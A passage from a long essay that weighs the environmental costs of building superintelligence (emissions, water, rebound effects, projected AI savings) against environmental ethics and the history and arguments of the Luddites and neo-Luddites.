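These numbers are large for one industry but small for the climate. The IPCC's best estimate is that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by 0.45°C. If data centres' annual emissions rise steadily from 180 million tonnes to the 350 million that the IEA expects in 2035, they will total about 2.7 billion tonnes over ten years and cause roughly 0.001°C of warming. Critics who blame AI for the present state of the climate are therefore mistaken. The case against the bet has to rest on future growth in emissions. With growth of 17% a year and no cleaner electricity, data centres would take about 34 years to emit as much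 annually as all fuel burning does today. With growth of 50% a year, they would take 13 years.

The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used by the power stations that supply them, and that this could reach 1,200 billion by 2030. People withdraw some 7,000 times the current amount from rivers, lakes and aquifers each year. The harm is local and depends on whether a company builds in a wet or dry place.

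Climate is also only part of the damage. Since 2009 Johan Rockström and other Earth scientists have described nine "planetary boundaries", limits within which the Earth should stay roughly as hospitable as it has been since the last ice age. The *Planetary Health Check* of 2025 found that humanity had crossed seven of them: climate, the integrity of the biosphere, land use, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, synthetic substances and, most recently, ocean acidity. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remained within bounds. Some ecomodernists object that several of these limits, such as those for land and nitrogen, don't mark a global tipping point, so where to draw them is partly arbitrary. The objection is fair, but the losses are real even where no threshold exists. A superintelligence that supplied unlimited clean energy would help with climate and ocean acidity, but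 it might do little to reduce farm runoff or restore cleared forests.

### Why efficiency may not help

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. The IEA estimates that if simple AI queries replaced every ordinary web search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' consumption. Total consumption is still rising, partly because of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use that cancels some or all of the saving.

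Suppose a company runs a million AI tasks a day at one watt-hour each, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours in total. New chips cut the energy per task by 90%, so the company expects to use 100 kilowatt-hours a day and save 900. But because each task now costs less, its staff run three times as many. The company uses 300 kilowatt-hours and saves 700, so this rebound cancels 22% of the expected saving. If the staff ran twelve times as many tasks, the company would use 1,200 kilowatt-hours, more than it did with the old chips. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this extreme case in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were raising Britain's coal consumption.

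If energy per task fell to a tenth in 2025 while AI data centres used 50% more electricity, they did the equivalent of fifteen times the previous year's tasks. This increase doesn't measure the rebound, because people would have used AI more anyway as it became more capable. They have also moved on to more energy-intensive tasks. Making a video, or having a program do a long job by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer.

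Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford applied Jevons' idea to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). They argue that the debate has focused on direct effects, such as data centres' use of power and water, and neglected how cheap AI changes the way people travel, shop and produce things. More efficient technology therefore can't guarantee less total harm, and the outcome also depends on business incentives, regulation and social habits. They want researchers to combine life-cycle accounts of the hardware with economic and social studies. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it doesn't estimate the overall size of AI's rebound effect.

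Elsewhere, rebound has usually cancelled only part of the energy saving. In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell found that for household heating and driving in rich countries, direct rebound generally cancels less than 30% of the saving. People stop wanting more heat once their homes are warm enough, but nobody has yet found a similar limit to how much computation people or companies want. A binding cap on carbon emissions would prevent any rebound from raising emissions, but few countries have a cap that covers their whole economy.

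### What AI could save

Advocates answer that AI will cut far more emissions than it causes. Brandt and Lesser (2023), Google's chief sustainability officer and Boston Consulting Group's global chair, argued that policies to enable AI could be among the most effective climate measures available. Both companies had a commercial interest in AI, but independent estimates also find large potential emissions cuts.

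The IEA calculated that spreading existing AI applications widely through industry, transport and buildings would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. Better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy, for example, and better routes and driving can save 5 to 10% in transport. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated": IEA report* (2025) gives the total reduction as about 5% of energy-related emissions, and quotes the agency's view that it is "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change."

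Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, reached a higher figure with colleagues in *Green and intelligent* (2025). They modelled how much AI could speed up the spread of renewable power, meat and dairy substitutes, and cleaner cars. They estimated that this would cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, compared with a future without the speed-up, while data centres and AI would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

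| Estimate for 2035 | Million tonnes a year | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre emissions, IEA's central case | 350 | how much companies build, and with what power |
| Data-centre emissions, IEA's high case | 500 | faster growth in AI |
| Savings, IEA | 1,400 | wide adoption of existing applications |
| Savings, Stern and colleagues | 3,200–5,400 | AI speeding up change in three sectors |

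The emissions figures come from IEA (2025) slides and the agency's later work. Like the savings figures, they are forecasts, but people will be able to check them against fuel and electricity records. Nobody can measure a saving directly, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI. If an office installs a smart thermostat and its gas bill falls by 10%, some of the fall may be due to a mild winter, or to a new boiler that the owner would have bought anyway.

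Companies are already building the data centres, so the emissions will also happen unless somebody stops them, whereas the savings depend on millions of separate decisions by factory managers, landlords and drivers. The IEA says that there is currently no momentum to ensure these applications spread, and that their total effect could be marginal. Its estimate of the savings is four times its central estimate of data-centre emissions, so the two would cancel out if only a quarter of the savings materialised. Rebound effects could shrink the savings further, for instance if people switched from trains and buses to self-driving cars.

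In its 2026 work, the agency estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, while the economic growth that AI brings could raise energy demand by 1 to 4%. On these figures, even achieving the full saving might leave energy use about where it would have been otherwise.

Such savings are also weak support for a race to superintelligence, because they come mostly from modest programs that spot methane leaks or adjust ventilation, and these don't need a gigawatt data centre. Society could get nearly all the savings in the IEA's estimate without trying to build anything smarter than a person. The bet that superintelligence would repair the damage done to build it depends on breakthroughs, which the IEA left out of its estimate.

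### Can a damaged planet produce the breakthrough?

The Canadian philosopher Kent Peacock argued in 2017 that singularity theorists such as Kurzweil have overlooked that the technological progress they forecast depends on a healthy biosphere. In his view, climate change and the loss of species are undermining the biosphere, so ecological trouble could prevent the intelligence explosion. He wanted societies to cultivate human ingenuity, without stopping research on information technology, because only human ingenuity had a record of producing the inventions that got the species through earlier crises.

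This looks too gloomy as a prediction about the next decade. Five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and they are now held back by shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections, none of which is mainly a result of ecological decline. AI has also begun to solve problems that had long defeated mathematicians, so humans are no longer the only ones with a record of ingenuity. But the dependence Peacock described is real, and it would continue after a superintelligence arrived, because the machine would still need mines and power stations and people would still need harvests.

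*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophy paper from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, disputes the idea that intelligence is one scale with superintelligence at the top. A bat, a caterpillar and a chimpanzee are each clever in ways that suit their own lives, and more of one ability need not bring more of another. The paper then presents a dilemma for anyone relying on superintelligence to solve climate change. A machine with every possible ability to the highest degree might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answer came too late. A more limited machine is more likely, but it might lack the ability the problem requires. It would also need enough freedom to set its own goals, some of which might be bad for people.

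Much of this argument is now out of date. The paper relies on the shortcomings of language models around 2023 and says there is no good reason to think that fluency in language leads to scientific creativity. Language models have since contributed decisive ideas to some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Mathematics differs from politics and field biology, so the point about different kinds of intelligence still has some force, but language models have proved capable of a great deal despite their limits.

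The paper also overstates its conclusion. It suggests that the attempt itself could cause human extinction through climate change, which is hard to reconcile with a thousandth of a degree of warming. It also infers that failure is much more likely than success because there is no strong evidence for success, but a lack of evidence supports only uncertainty.

Its best argument is that climate change and poverty are hard to solve largely because many parties who act in their own short-term interest would have to change together. A solution has to work, be affordable, and be morally acceptable to the people it affects. Such a solution may not exist, however clever the machine that looks for it. Temple (2024) likewise replied to Altman in MIT Technology Review that technology alone can't solve global warming and that nobody is in a position to promise otherwise.

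The evidence largely supports them. The IEA has reported for years that oil and gas companies could stop a substantial share of their methane leaks at no net cost, because they could sell the gas they caught, yet the leaks continue. In November 2026, according to Evans, governments at the COP31 climate talks failed to adopt a goal of meeting 35% of energy demand with electricity by 2035, even though an oil crisis gave most of them a selfish reason to want it. Schmidt himself said the climate goals were missed because we aren't organised to meet them. If he is right, better technology from a superintelligence would leave the main obstacle in place.

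But technology can change what is politically possible. Solar panels spread once they became cheap, and buyers didn't have to care about the climate. Evans reports that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, and that the IEA expects renewables to be the world's largest energy source by the early 2040s. A remedy that saves money needs much less cooperation than one that costs extra. The political objection is therefore weaker for energy than for fisheries and forests, where somebody profits from the destruction itself.

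### The best case for the bet

Defenders can say, first, that AI companies are already paying for clean technology that others will use, and that this early demand lowers prices for everyone. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that technology firms signed about 40% of corporate deals for renewable power that year, and that the planned capacity of small nuclear reactors to supply data centres grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts. One data-centre operator has ordered the largest battery ever by energy capacity.

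The official estimates exclude discoveries such as better batteries, cheap fusion, crops that need less fertiliser and cement that emits no carbon. A good idea can make a large difference in each of these fields, and a machine that can run thousands of lines of research at once might find one decades early. If it could also direct robots, it could build the new equipment at the explosive speed that Binder describes, though that speed also worries ecologists.

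The carbon arithmetic favours the defenders more than their critics admit. Ten years of data-centre emissions come to about 2.7 billion tonnes, and the world emits 35 billion tonnes a year by burning fuel. So if the build-out has a better than 8% chance of ending those emissions one year sooner, it can be expected to prevent more carbon emissions than it causes. The required chance rises if the extra growth is included. If AI's boost to energy demand climbs to 4% over the decade, the top of the IEA's range, and emissions rise in proportion, the total is about 9.7 billion tonnes and the required chance is about 28%. A defender could reasonably believe that the chance is high enough, particularly if the remedy arrived ten years sooner instead of one.

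The technology could be built without most of the emissions that this calculation treats as necessary. Companies burn gas because they can get it sooner than a grid connection or a new reactor. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas plants on data-centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States. The extra emissions let companies start earlier, so the fair comparison is between dirty AI now and cleaner AI somewhat later. Schmidt's choice between betting on AI and constraining it leaves out the option of building cleaner AI later.

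Repairing the damage would also require a minimum amount of energy. To remove carbon dioxide from the air, a machine has to separate each molecule from about 2,400 others, and thermodynamics sets the minimum energy for this at 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne, whoever designs the machine. Removing a single year's emissions would take at least 4,200 TWh, or 15% of the world's current annual electricity supply, and today's equipment needs more than ten times the minimum. A superintelligence might get close to the limit, but someone would still have to build the plants and pay to run them, and removing carbon dioxide earns no money by itself.

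### What would decide the matter

Several of the premises could be tested within a few years. Researchers could measure how much energy AI saves by comparing similar buildings, factories or power grids that do and don't use it, and tracking their total energy use long enough to catch any rebound. One AI-designed battery or solar cell that sold for less than its rivals would strongly support the claim about breakthroughs. A list of promising materials would be much weaker evidence, because most of the delay comes later, in laboratories and factories. Methane leaks are a good test of whether people use remedies once they have them. AI can already find the leaks from satellite images, so if companies still don't repair them, there is little reason to expect them to act on subtler advice.

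Later repair could not undo all the earlier damage, because some of it is permanent. The IPCC expects 70 to 90% of warm-water coral reefs to disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C, and even in the IEA's most hopeful scenario, warming stays above 1.5°C for decades. Surviving corals could recolonise a cooler ocean, but species that lived only on the lost reefs would be extinct. Greenland's ice would take thousands of years to grow back.

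A superintelligence might be able to restore some extinct species, but for most it would have no genome to copy. In 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago, but its animals are grey wolves with 20 edits to their genes. A superintelligence could copy the whole genome of a lost species if somebody had preserved it, though the young would have no parents to learn from and perhaps no habitat. Biologists have named around two million species and think that several million more exist. When one of these unnamed species dies out unseen, the information needed to rebuild it is lost too.

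## Is the living world worth more than what would replace it?

A singularity could leave the climate stable and people prosperous, and still replace most of the living world with something else. Whether that would be a loss depends largely on whether forests, whales and beetles have intrinsic value, meaning value for their own sake, apart from their use to anyone. Philosophers have debated this since the early 1970s, mostly while considering threats such as dams and whaling.

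### What would replace it

Kurzweil says openly that in his sixth epoch, computronium replaces ordinary matter. In *The technology of universal intelligence*, an interviewer asked whether the expansion of intelligence was an end in itself, and Kurzweil (2003) supposed that one could call it that. Taken literally, the plan applies to the matter in a forest as well as in an asteroid.

The opening chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book, which The Kurzweil Library hosts, explains exponential growth with a story about a man who stays at home to look after the fish in his lake. He goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water, and returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and the fish dead. An ecologist would probably pay more attention to the death of the fish than to how fast the lily pads spread.

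In *Technotopia and the Death of Nature* (2002), James John Bell interpreted such forecasts as predicting the end of nature. Bell worked for an environmental group in Chicago and had published an earlier version of the essay in the Earth First! Journal. He described the singularity as the point where technology and nature become one, but he thought they were also competing and that in the end "there could be only one winner". He believed the real result of progress would be mass extinction.

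His evidence doesn't quite support that. He cited a forecast that up to a fifth of all species would disappear within thirty years, but he blamed mining, industrial farming, introduced animals and population growth, none of which depends on a singularity. The forecast also looks far too high. A fifth of the roughly two million named species would be 400,000. The forecast period has about five years left, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature has recorded only around 900 extinctions since 1500. Many extinctions go unrecorded, because the union has assessed fewer than one in ten named species, but the gap is very wide.

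Bell's other claim, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that if technology absorbs nature, nature as something separate ends, even if every species survives in the machines' care. Calling that a loss requires an argument that nature had value as something separate.

### The last man

Richard Routley, a logician who later took the name Sylvan, published the best-known argument in 1973. His paper, which the anthology *The Ethics of the Environment* reprints, attacks a principle that he found at the heart of Western ethics: people may do as they wish, provided that they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. He called this "basic (human) chauvinism" and offered a counterexample. The last man alive, after the collapse of the world system, goes about killing every animal and plant he can, painlessly if you like. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, sets out the logic:

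1. If the liberal principle is true, the last man may do this.
2. He may not do this.
3. So the liberal principle is false.

Routley's conclusion in the 1973 paper is narrower than it is usually taken to be. He claimed only that a sound ethic must have environmental grounds for condemning the last man. As Lamb points out, the paper never mentions intrinsic value. Other philosophers soon proposed it to explain why the last man acts wrongly.

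In a second version, radiation has made the last generation sterile. These people exterminate the wild animals, empty the seas of fish and turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations, all for respectable reasons such as meeting their reasonable needs. Routley wanted to show that such destruction can be wrong even without malice. This version is closer to the pursuit of a singularity, because the people building one also have respectable reasons.

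Routley's "great entrepreneur" is closer still. He is a last man who owns automated factories and farms. He makes cars from recyclable materials, sells them to a dummy buyer and scraps them at once, which raises gross world product. Forty-five years later, Pueyo described an economy in which machines sell to one another and growth serves no one. Routley's example is a good test of whether growth has value in itself, because it is hard to find any value in making cars only to scrap them.

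The argument depends on an intuition, and the philosopher Don Mannison asked what anyone could say to people who don't share it. The intuition may also be a habit formed in real life, where someone who destroys a forest almost always harms somebody, and our disapproval may persist after a philosopher removes the victims from the story. Another explanation is that the last man shows bad character. Rolston (1995), in *Duties to Endangered Species*, replies that destroying a worthless thing wouldn't show bad character, so this explanation assumes the value it was meant to replace. His reply seems hasty, since a man who smashes things for fun may worry us even if the things are junk. But an appeal to character does little to explain what is wrong with the last people, who have no such motive.

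The intuition also has a limit. Donald Scherer, whose essay is in the same anthology as Routley's, imagined three planets: Lifeless, Flora (which has plants) and Fauna (which also has animals). Most people see nothing inherently wrong with destroying Lifeless, but hesitate over Flora. By that standard, it would be wrong for a civilisation to turn the Amazon into computers, but not to do the same to asteroids.

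### Naess, Rolston and Katz

In 1973, the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess distinguished shallow ecology from deep ecology. Shallow ecologists fight pollution and resource depletion for the sake of people, mainly in rich countries, while deep ecologists also care about other species and the distant future. A superintelligence that cleaned the air and ended scarcity would leave a shallow ecologist with little to object to, but a deep ecologist could still object that it had left no room for other species, such as wolves.

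Naess held that all organisms have an equal right "to live and blossom", though he qualified this as true "in principle" because nothing can live without some killing. In 1984 he and George Sessions proposed a more usable rule, that people may reduce the richness and diversity of life only to satisfy vital needs. This rule would allow a vaccine factory but not a continent of data centres for ever more entertainment. What else it allows depends largely on which needs count as vital, and transhumanists would say that escaping death is one of them.

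Holmes Rolston, an American philosopher, finds the value in species. He accepts the familiar arguments that species may supply medicines, that they hold ecosystems together like the rivets in an aeroplane, and that they are a record of natural history. Superintelligence would weaken all these arguments, because it might design the medicines, replace the rivets and copy the record. But Rolston thinks these arguments miss the main point. For example, he would save the tidal shore beggar-tick, an increasingly rare plant whose relatives are common weeds, even though it is probably of no use to anyone.

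A species, in his account, is a living lineage that passes through individuals and changes as it goes. People ought to protect the process that produces species more than the forms themselves. This is the best argument against a substitute, because a vault containing every genome, or a perfect simulation of a rainforest, would keep the forms but stop the process. So would a park where machines held every population exactly as it is now.

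Kurzweil's answer is that technology continues evolution. If a creative process is what matters, a civilisation of evolving machines might also have value. Rolston's argument doesn't rule this out, but it gives no reason to end a process that has run on Earth for some four billion years to start a new one, if there is room for both.

Eric Katz objects to repairing nature, a milder intervention than replacing it. In *The Call of the Wild* (1992), he holds that nature has value to the extent that human technology has not modified it. Hettinger, in *Nature Restoration as a Paradigm for the Human Relationship with Nature*, quotes his view that a restored nature is "an artifact created to meet human satisfactions and interests". On this account, a coral reef rebuilt by a superintelligence would be an artificial imitation of the original.

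Katz's argument also applies to the most attractive picture of machines and nature together. Giordano's *Chiron and the Machines of Loving Grace* discusses Richard Brautigan's poem about a "cybernetic meadow", where deer stroll past computers and kindly machines watch over everyone. The forecaster Paul Saffo read the poem with approval at a 2007 conference on the singularity. Giordano doubts that the machines would be kind, because they serve an economic system programmed for growth. Katz could object even if they were kind, because a meadow that exists only because machines allow it isn't wild. Neo-Luddites such as Theodore Roszak and Paul Kingsnorth love the wild in a similar way.

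But Katz's standard is too strict. Climate change has modified every ecosystem on Earth, so no untouched nature remains to protect. Hettinger raises another problem in teaching notes on *The Big Lie*, Katz's essay against restoration: if restoring a place turns it into an artefact, Katz can support cleaning up a river for people's sake but not for the river's own. The descendants of the wolves that biologists released in Yellowstone in 1995 hunt and breed without human direction, and it seems odd to call them artefacts.

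King (2019), in *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration*, regards restoration as collaboration with nature. Ladkin thinks restoration avoids domination if people act as nature's partners, aim for healthy land and more biodiversity, commit to learning from the land, and take the land's own "projects" into account. A superintelligence could in principle do all this if it often left things alone.

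### Ito against the single measure

In *Resisting Reduction* (2017), Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, objects to the way of thinking behind the singularity. He compares an ecosystem to a market with many currencies. Sunlight, water and carbon dioxide become sugar and oxygen, other organisms turn these into something else, and no master currency measures it all. Ito contrasts this with modern society, which uses money and power as its master currencies. He likens companies that pursue unlimited growth to cancer cells, which spread without regard to their function in the body.

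Ito sees belief in the singularity as a new religion that applies the worship of growth to computing. He expects natural growth to follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. More computation, he says, makes us only "more computationally powerful", and giving a system more power doesn't enable it to regulate itself. He would replace control with humility and measure success by flourishing, which he defines by vigour and health instead of scale. He thinks laws and technical fixes matter less than a change of culture, which he expects to spread through music and the arts.

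Suppose a planner uses a single measure, such as computation or money, and a hectare of servers scores 1% higher than a hectare of forest. The planner will convert every hectare, because a forest scores the same whether it is the last one or one of thousands. Routley made the same complaint about economics in 1973. He wrote that if nobody knew blue whales existed, "rational" decision-making based on human preferences would do nothing to save them.

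Ito's biology is less secure. Cells do have something like a master currency, since all known organisms run on a molecule called ATP. Natural selection also favours one thing, leaving descendants. Organisms have sometimes grown without restraint until they poisoned much of the life around them, as the first oxygen-producing bacteria may have done. Ito's argument is better as advice about goals than as a description of nature. It is an objection to Kurzweil's sixth epoch, whose standard is density of computation, but not to every superintelligence, because a machine could pursue many goals at once.

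### Does value need someone to value it?

The oldest objection to intrinsic value in nature is that things matter only if they matter to someone. In Mannison's words, "a world sans valuers is eo ipso a world sans values". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to create natural beauty that no human being could ever contemplate. In 1903 G. E. Moore disagreed. He imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. But Lamb reports that Moore later gave up this view, and by 1942 held that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience.

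Routley and Routley answer in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* that nobody can settle this by definition, since the ordinary meaning of "value" isn't restricted to human concerns. Green notes a harder problem from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, which is that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, and it is unclear how we could detect them.

Ecological critics can concede that value comes only from valuers, because living people do value forests. Many want them to go on existing after everyone who now enjoys them is dead, which is no stranger than wanting one's grandchildren to do well. A prosperous singularity would also have plenty of valuers. Moore's later claim that nothing is good without experience does damage the critics' case, because a forest would then count only through what its animals and visitors feel.

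### Suffering in the wild

Wild animals' experiences may be mostly unpleasant. Roots of Progress' *The Surrender of the Gods, Part 2* describes nature as full of strife and conflict rather than harmonious. A large female cod can release several million eggs in a season, but in a stable population each pair leaves, on average, only two young that live to breed. Nearly all the rest die early, many of them starved or eaten. If they can feel, a typical cod has a short life that ends badly.

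The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995, from a model of evolution, that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng reported an error in the model, and the corrected version does not settle which is greater. Nobody knows whether a fish larva feels anything, and the answer could greatly change the balance.

This reply supports the singularity in two ways. A superintelligence might relieve wild animals' suffering by treating their diseases or limiting their births, which people can't do on a large scale. And if most wild lives are worse than no life, replacing a jungle with computers would be a mercy. But we don't know whether most wild lives are that bad, which is a good reason to reject the second argument, particularly as nobody could undo the replacement. Machines might also increase the suffering, for example by seeding other planets with animals.

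Defenders of wild nature still have to justify the suffering in it. Rolston can say that a lineage has a value that no sum of pleasures and pains captures, but he then has to accept the pain of countless individuals for the sake of that value. Few people would accept this if the individuals were human. The British philosopher Mary Midgley thought that no single principle could settle conflicts between animals and ecosystems, and that people should keep harm to animals to a minimum while protecting the places they live in. A superintelligence that followed her advice would intervene in the wild more than Katz would allow.

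### Digital minds

The computers might have value of their own. A sidebar to Bell's essay quotes Kurzweil's prediction that machines will be "conscious, feeling beings" who deserve the same rights as people. If Kurzweil is right, Routley's last man, who leaves nobody behind, is a poor comparison.

Environmental ethicists may find it hard to exclude such machines. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1978 that anything with a good of its own deserves moral consideration, and he took this to include all living things. Scherer's plants on Flora qualify partly because they repair and reproduce themselves. A robot that repaired and copied itself would qualify on those grounds too, whether or not it felt anything. *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism* (Carter, 2005) describes the philosopher Robin Attfield's view that the good of every living being has intrinsic value, but not equal value. If digital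 minds also counted, such a ranking would probably place one with a rich inner life far above a fern.

However, nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything. If the machines felt nothing, a planet of computronium would be worthless by Moore's later standard. Digital minds can also run almost anywhere that has power and cooling, whereas a rainforest needs the Earth. So even someone who values a digital mind more than a rainforest has little reason to replace the rainforest with one.

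### The ageing Sun

Technology may also be the only thing that can save the living world in the long run. The Sun is getting about 1% brighter every hundred million years, and in roughly a billion years the Earth will probably be too hot for most plants and animals. A technological civilisation could shade the planet or carry living things elsewhere. Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* quotes Kurzweil's hope that intelligence will become powerful enough "to change the destiny of the universe".

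This is a strong objection to Katz, who would apparently have to regard a shaded Earth as worth less than a wild one, even though the alternative to shading is a dead Earth. But it is a weak argument for hurrying. A pause of a thousand years would use up a millionth of the time available, and our species has existed for only about 300,000 years. A civilisation could take a very long time to develop the technology and still have it well before it was needed, as long as it didn't destroy itself or lose its knowledge in the meantime.

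### A ban or a weight?

Even if nature has intrinsic value, destroying some of it may still be permissible. Rolston's 1995 article would allow destruction that has an "overriding justification producing greater value", which treats intrinsic value as a strong reason that can be outweighed. But in *Creation*, Rolston says that extinction is forever and that "when danger is ultimate, absolutes become relevant", which sounds like a ban.

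American law has both put the survival of a species above other interests and weighed it against them. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter, because Congress had given endangered species "the highest of priorities". The same year, Congress set up a committee that could allow a project to go ahead even if it would cause an extinction, and in 1979 Congress passed a law exempting the dam. The fish survived elsewhere, and in 2025 biologists reported that it was never a separate species.

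Giving nature a weight in decisions protects it poorly when technology is accelerating. Suppose a planner divides land between forest and computers, and each use has diminishing returns, with its value rising as the square root of its area. If computers are worth *r* times as much as forest on the same area, the best share for forest is 1 ÷ (1 + *r*²), which falls as *r* rises.

| Value of computers relative to forest (*r*) | Best share of land for forest |
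|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% |

If *r* doubled every year, the forest's share would fall from half to a ten-thousandth in less than seven years, even though people valued forests no less than before. The square root is only an illustration, but the forest's share would shrink under any similar rule. Only a fixed minimum prevents this, such as the biologist E. O. Wilson's proposal to leave half the Earth to other species.

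Once industry can leave the planet, sparing the Earth means giving up only a small share of the available resources. The Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the Sun's planets, though about half the mass of the rocky ones, and it catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Giving the living world almost any positive weight would then be enough to protect it, so the danger is greatest before industry can leave.

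Critics of the singularity can treat the intrinsic value of living things as a ban on destroying species or as one consideration to weigh against others. A ban would help their case more, because they wouldn't have to compare a reef with a cured disease. But a strict ban would also forbid many farms, roads and dams, and it would allow a singularity confined to lifeless rock. If intrinsic value is weighed against the benefits of a singularity, critics still have to show that those benefits are too small. Either way, the value of the living world supports strict conditions on a singularity more readily than outright refusal. It becomes a reason for refusal if nobody could hold a superintelligence, or the companies and states competing to use it, to those conditions.

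## What do neo-Luddites object to in modern technology?

Neo-Luddites mostly object to how modern technologies work together, how large they grow and who decides to build them. Few neo-Luddites object to every device. But they doubt that anyone could hold a superintelligence to strict conditions, because they think people have already lost control of much simpler machines.

### What the Luddites wanted

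Between 1811 and 1817, textile workers in the English Midlands and North broke machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Knitters in Nottinghamshire smashed stocking frames, croppers in Yorkshire (who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth) smashed shearing frames, and weavers in Lancashire attacked mills that used power looms. The stocking frame was over two hundred years old by then, and the knitters used it themselves. They objected to employers who made shoddy stockings on wide frames, hired workers who hadn't served apprenticeships and cut pay.

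According to a review in American Scientist, historians disagree about why the Luddites broke machines. Some think the workers hated the machines themselves. Others see the sabotage as bargaining, since strikes were illegal and the frames were the owners' most exposed property. Bargaining fits the knitters better, while hatred of the machines fits the croppers, whose whole trade the shearing frame replaced.

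The American historian Theodore Roszak favoured the second. He says in *In Defense of the Living Earth* that the workers petitioned the owners and then Parliament, and turned to sabotage only when both ignored them. He thought they would have settled for a living wage and some job security, and might then have welcomed the new looms, because cheap cotton meant clean underwear and better health. He also wrote that they attacked only one person, an owner whom they killed. This understates their violence, since raiders also shot and wounded a guard at a Loughborough lace factory in 1816. The state was far more violent. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January.

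The Luddites left no creed. Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* describes their attacks as local and says that for the next 180 years "Luddite" was a fringe word for an irrational fear of machines.

### Reclaiming the name

Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, tried to reclaim the word "Luddite" shortly after writing a book about people injured by asbestos, pesticides, radiation or contraceptive devices. In *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*, Glendinning (1990) insisted that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology" and reject only technologies that destroy lives and communities, or that come from a belief in progress through machines and possessions. She held that all technologies are political, because people design them to serve particular interests. She also distrusted purely personal judgements, because someone who says "I couldn't live without my word processor"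 is leaving out the workers exposed to toxic chemicals in electronics factories. She wanted people to consider what a technology takes away and who loses it, as well as its benefits.

These are good questions to ask about a singularity, because its advocates mostly promise benefits to individuals, such as a longer life or a quicker mind. Her programme is less convincing. She wanted to dismantle nuclear, chemical, genetic, electromagnetic and computer technologies, and television. Taken literally, dismantling "electromagnetic technologies" would eliminate the power grid, radio and hospital scanners, which is hard to reconcile with her claim not to be against technology. She opposed nuclear power because it causes disease and death, but coal kills far more people per unit of electricity.

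Kirkpatrick Sale's *Rebels Against the Future* (1995) is a history of the Luddites that turns into an attack on what he calls the second Industrial Revolution, brought about by computers. In its conclusion, which he quotes in CounterPunch's *2020* (2019), Sale argued that industrialism aims at little more than prosperity and "perhaps longevity", and causes so much social decay and environmental destruction that neither societies nor ecosystems could bear it for more than a few decades. Kurzweil promises prosperity and longevity on a vastly larger scale, so if Sale is right about the damage, the objection applies to Kurzweil too.

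Roszak summed up the neo-Luddite programme as "scale down, slow down, decentralize, democratize". He thought an invention could be harmless on a small scale, but that the pursuit of profit ensured it would grow. His list of high technology's temptations includes perfect babies, "medical immortality" and space colonies, which singularity advocates also promise.

The movement has never been very organised. In Sale's survey, *The Neo-Luddites*, it ranges from victims' groups to Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote an early chatbot and later called for "a moratorium on progress". Some of Sale's closest parallels to 1811 come from poor countries. At Piparwar in eastern India, a mining project took over villagers' common land and gave a few of them work using baskets to load coal onto trains. When managers mechanised that job too, in 1990, the loaders and about fifteen thousand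 supporters stopped work at the siding for ten days. Police later shot one man dead, and the machines stayed in use.

The best-known figure on the violent fringe was Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs, hoping to start a revolution against industrial society. Other neo-Luddites share much of his criticism of that society, as Sale admitted in a remark quoted in Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back*. But most of them write, protest, go to court or change how they live, and the saboteurs among them usually attack machines, not people. However, Sale's survey includes a Basque attack on a nuclear station in the late 1970s that reportedly killed two workers.

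### Technology as a system

Glendinning and Sale both rely on earlier writers' idea that technologies form a system and that people end up rearranging society to keep it running.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul held the most extreme version. He wrote about "technique", meaning any method people adopt for its efficiency, including office procedures, propaganda and athletic training as well as machines. In his view, once somebody shows that one method is more efficient than another, people will almost certainly adopt it. The new method causes problems, and people look for more methods to solve them. Each step is sensible, but the result is a world that nobody chose. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) wrote of technique that it is "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided".

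Ellul had already met the argument for merging with machines. He quoted the journalist Robert Jungk's view that human beings aren't up to the demands of a technical age, so instruments must make up for their shortcomings. Ellul saw thinking machines as just more technique, which people would need to cope with the technique they already had. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) added that technology tends to replace the whole natural ecosystem. He dreaded this outcome, which comes close to Kurzweil's sixth epoch.

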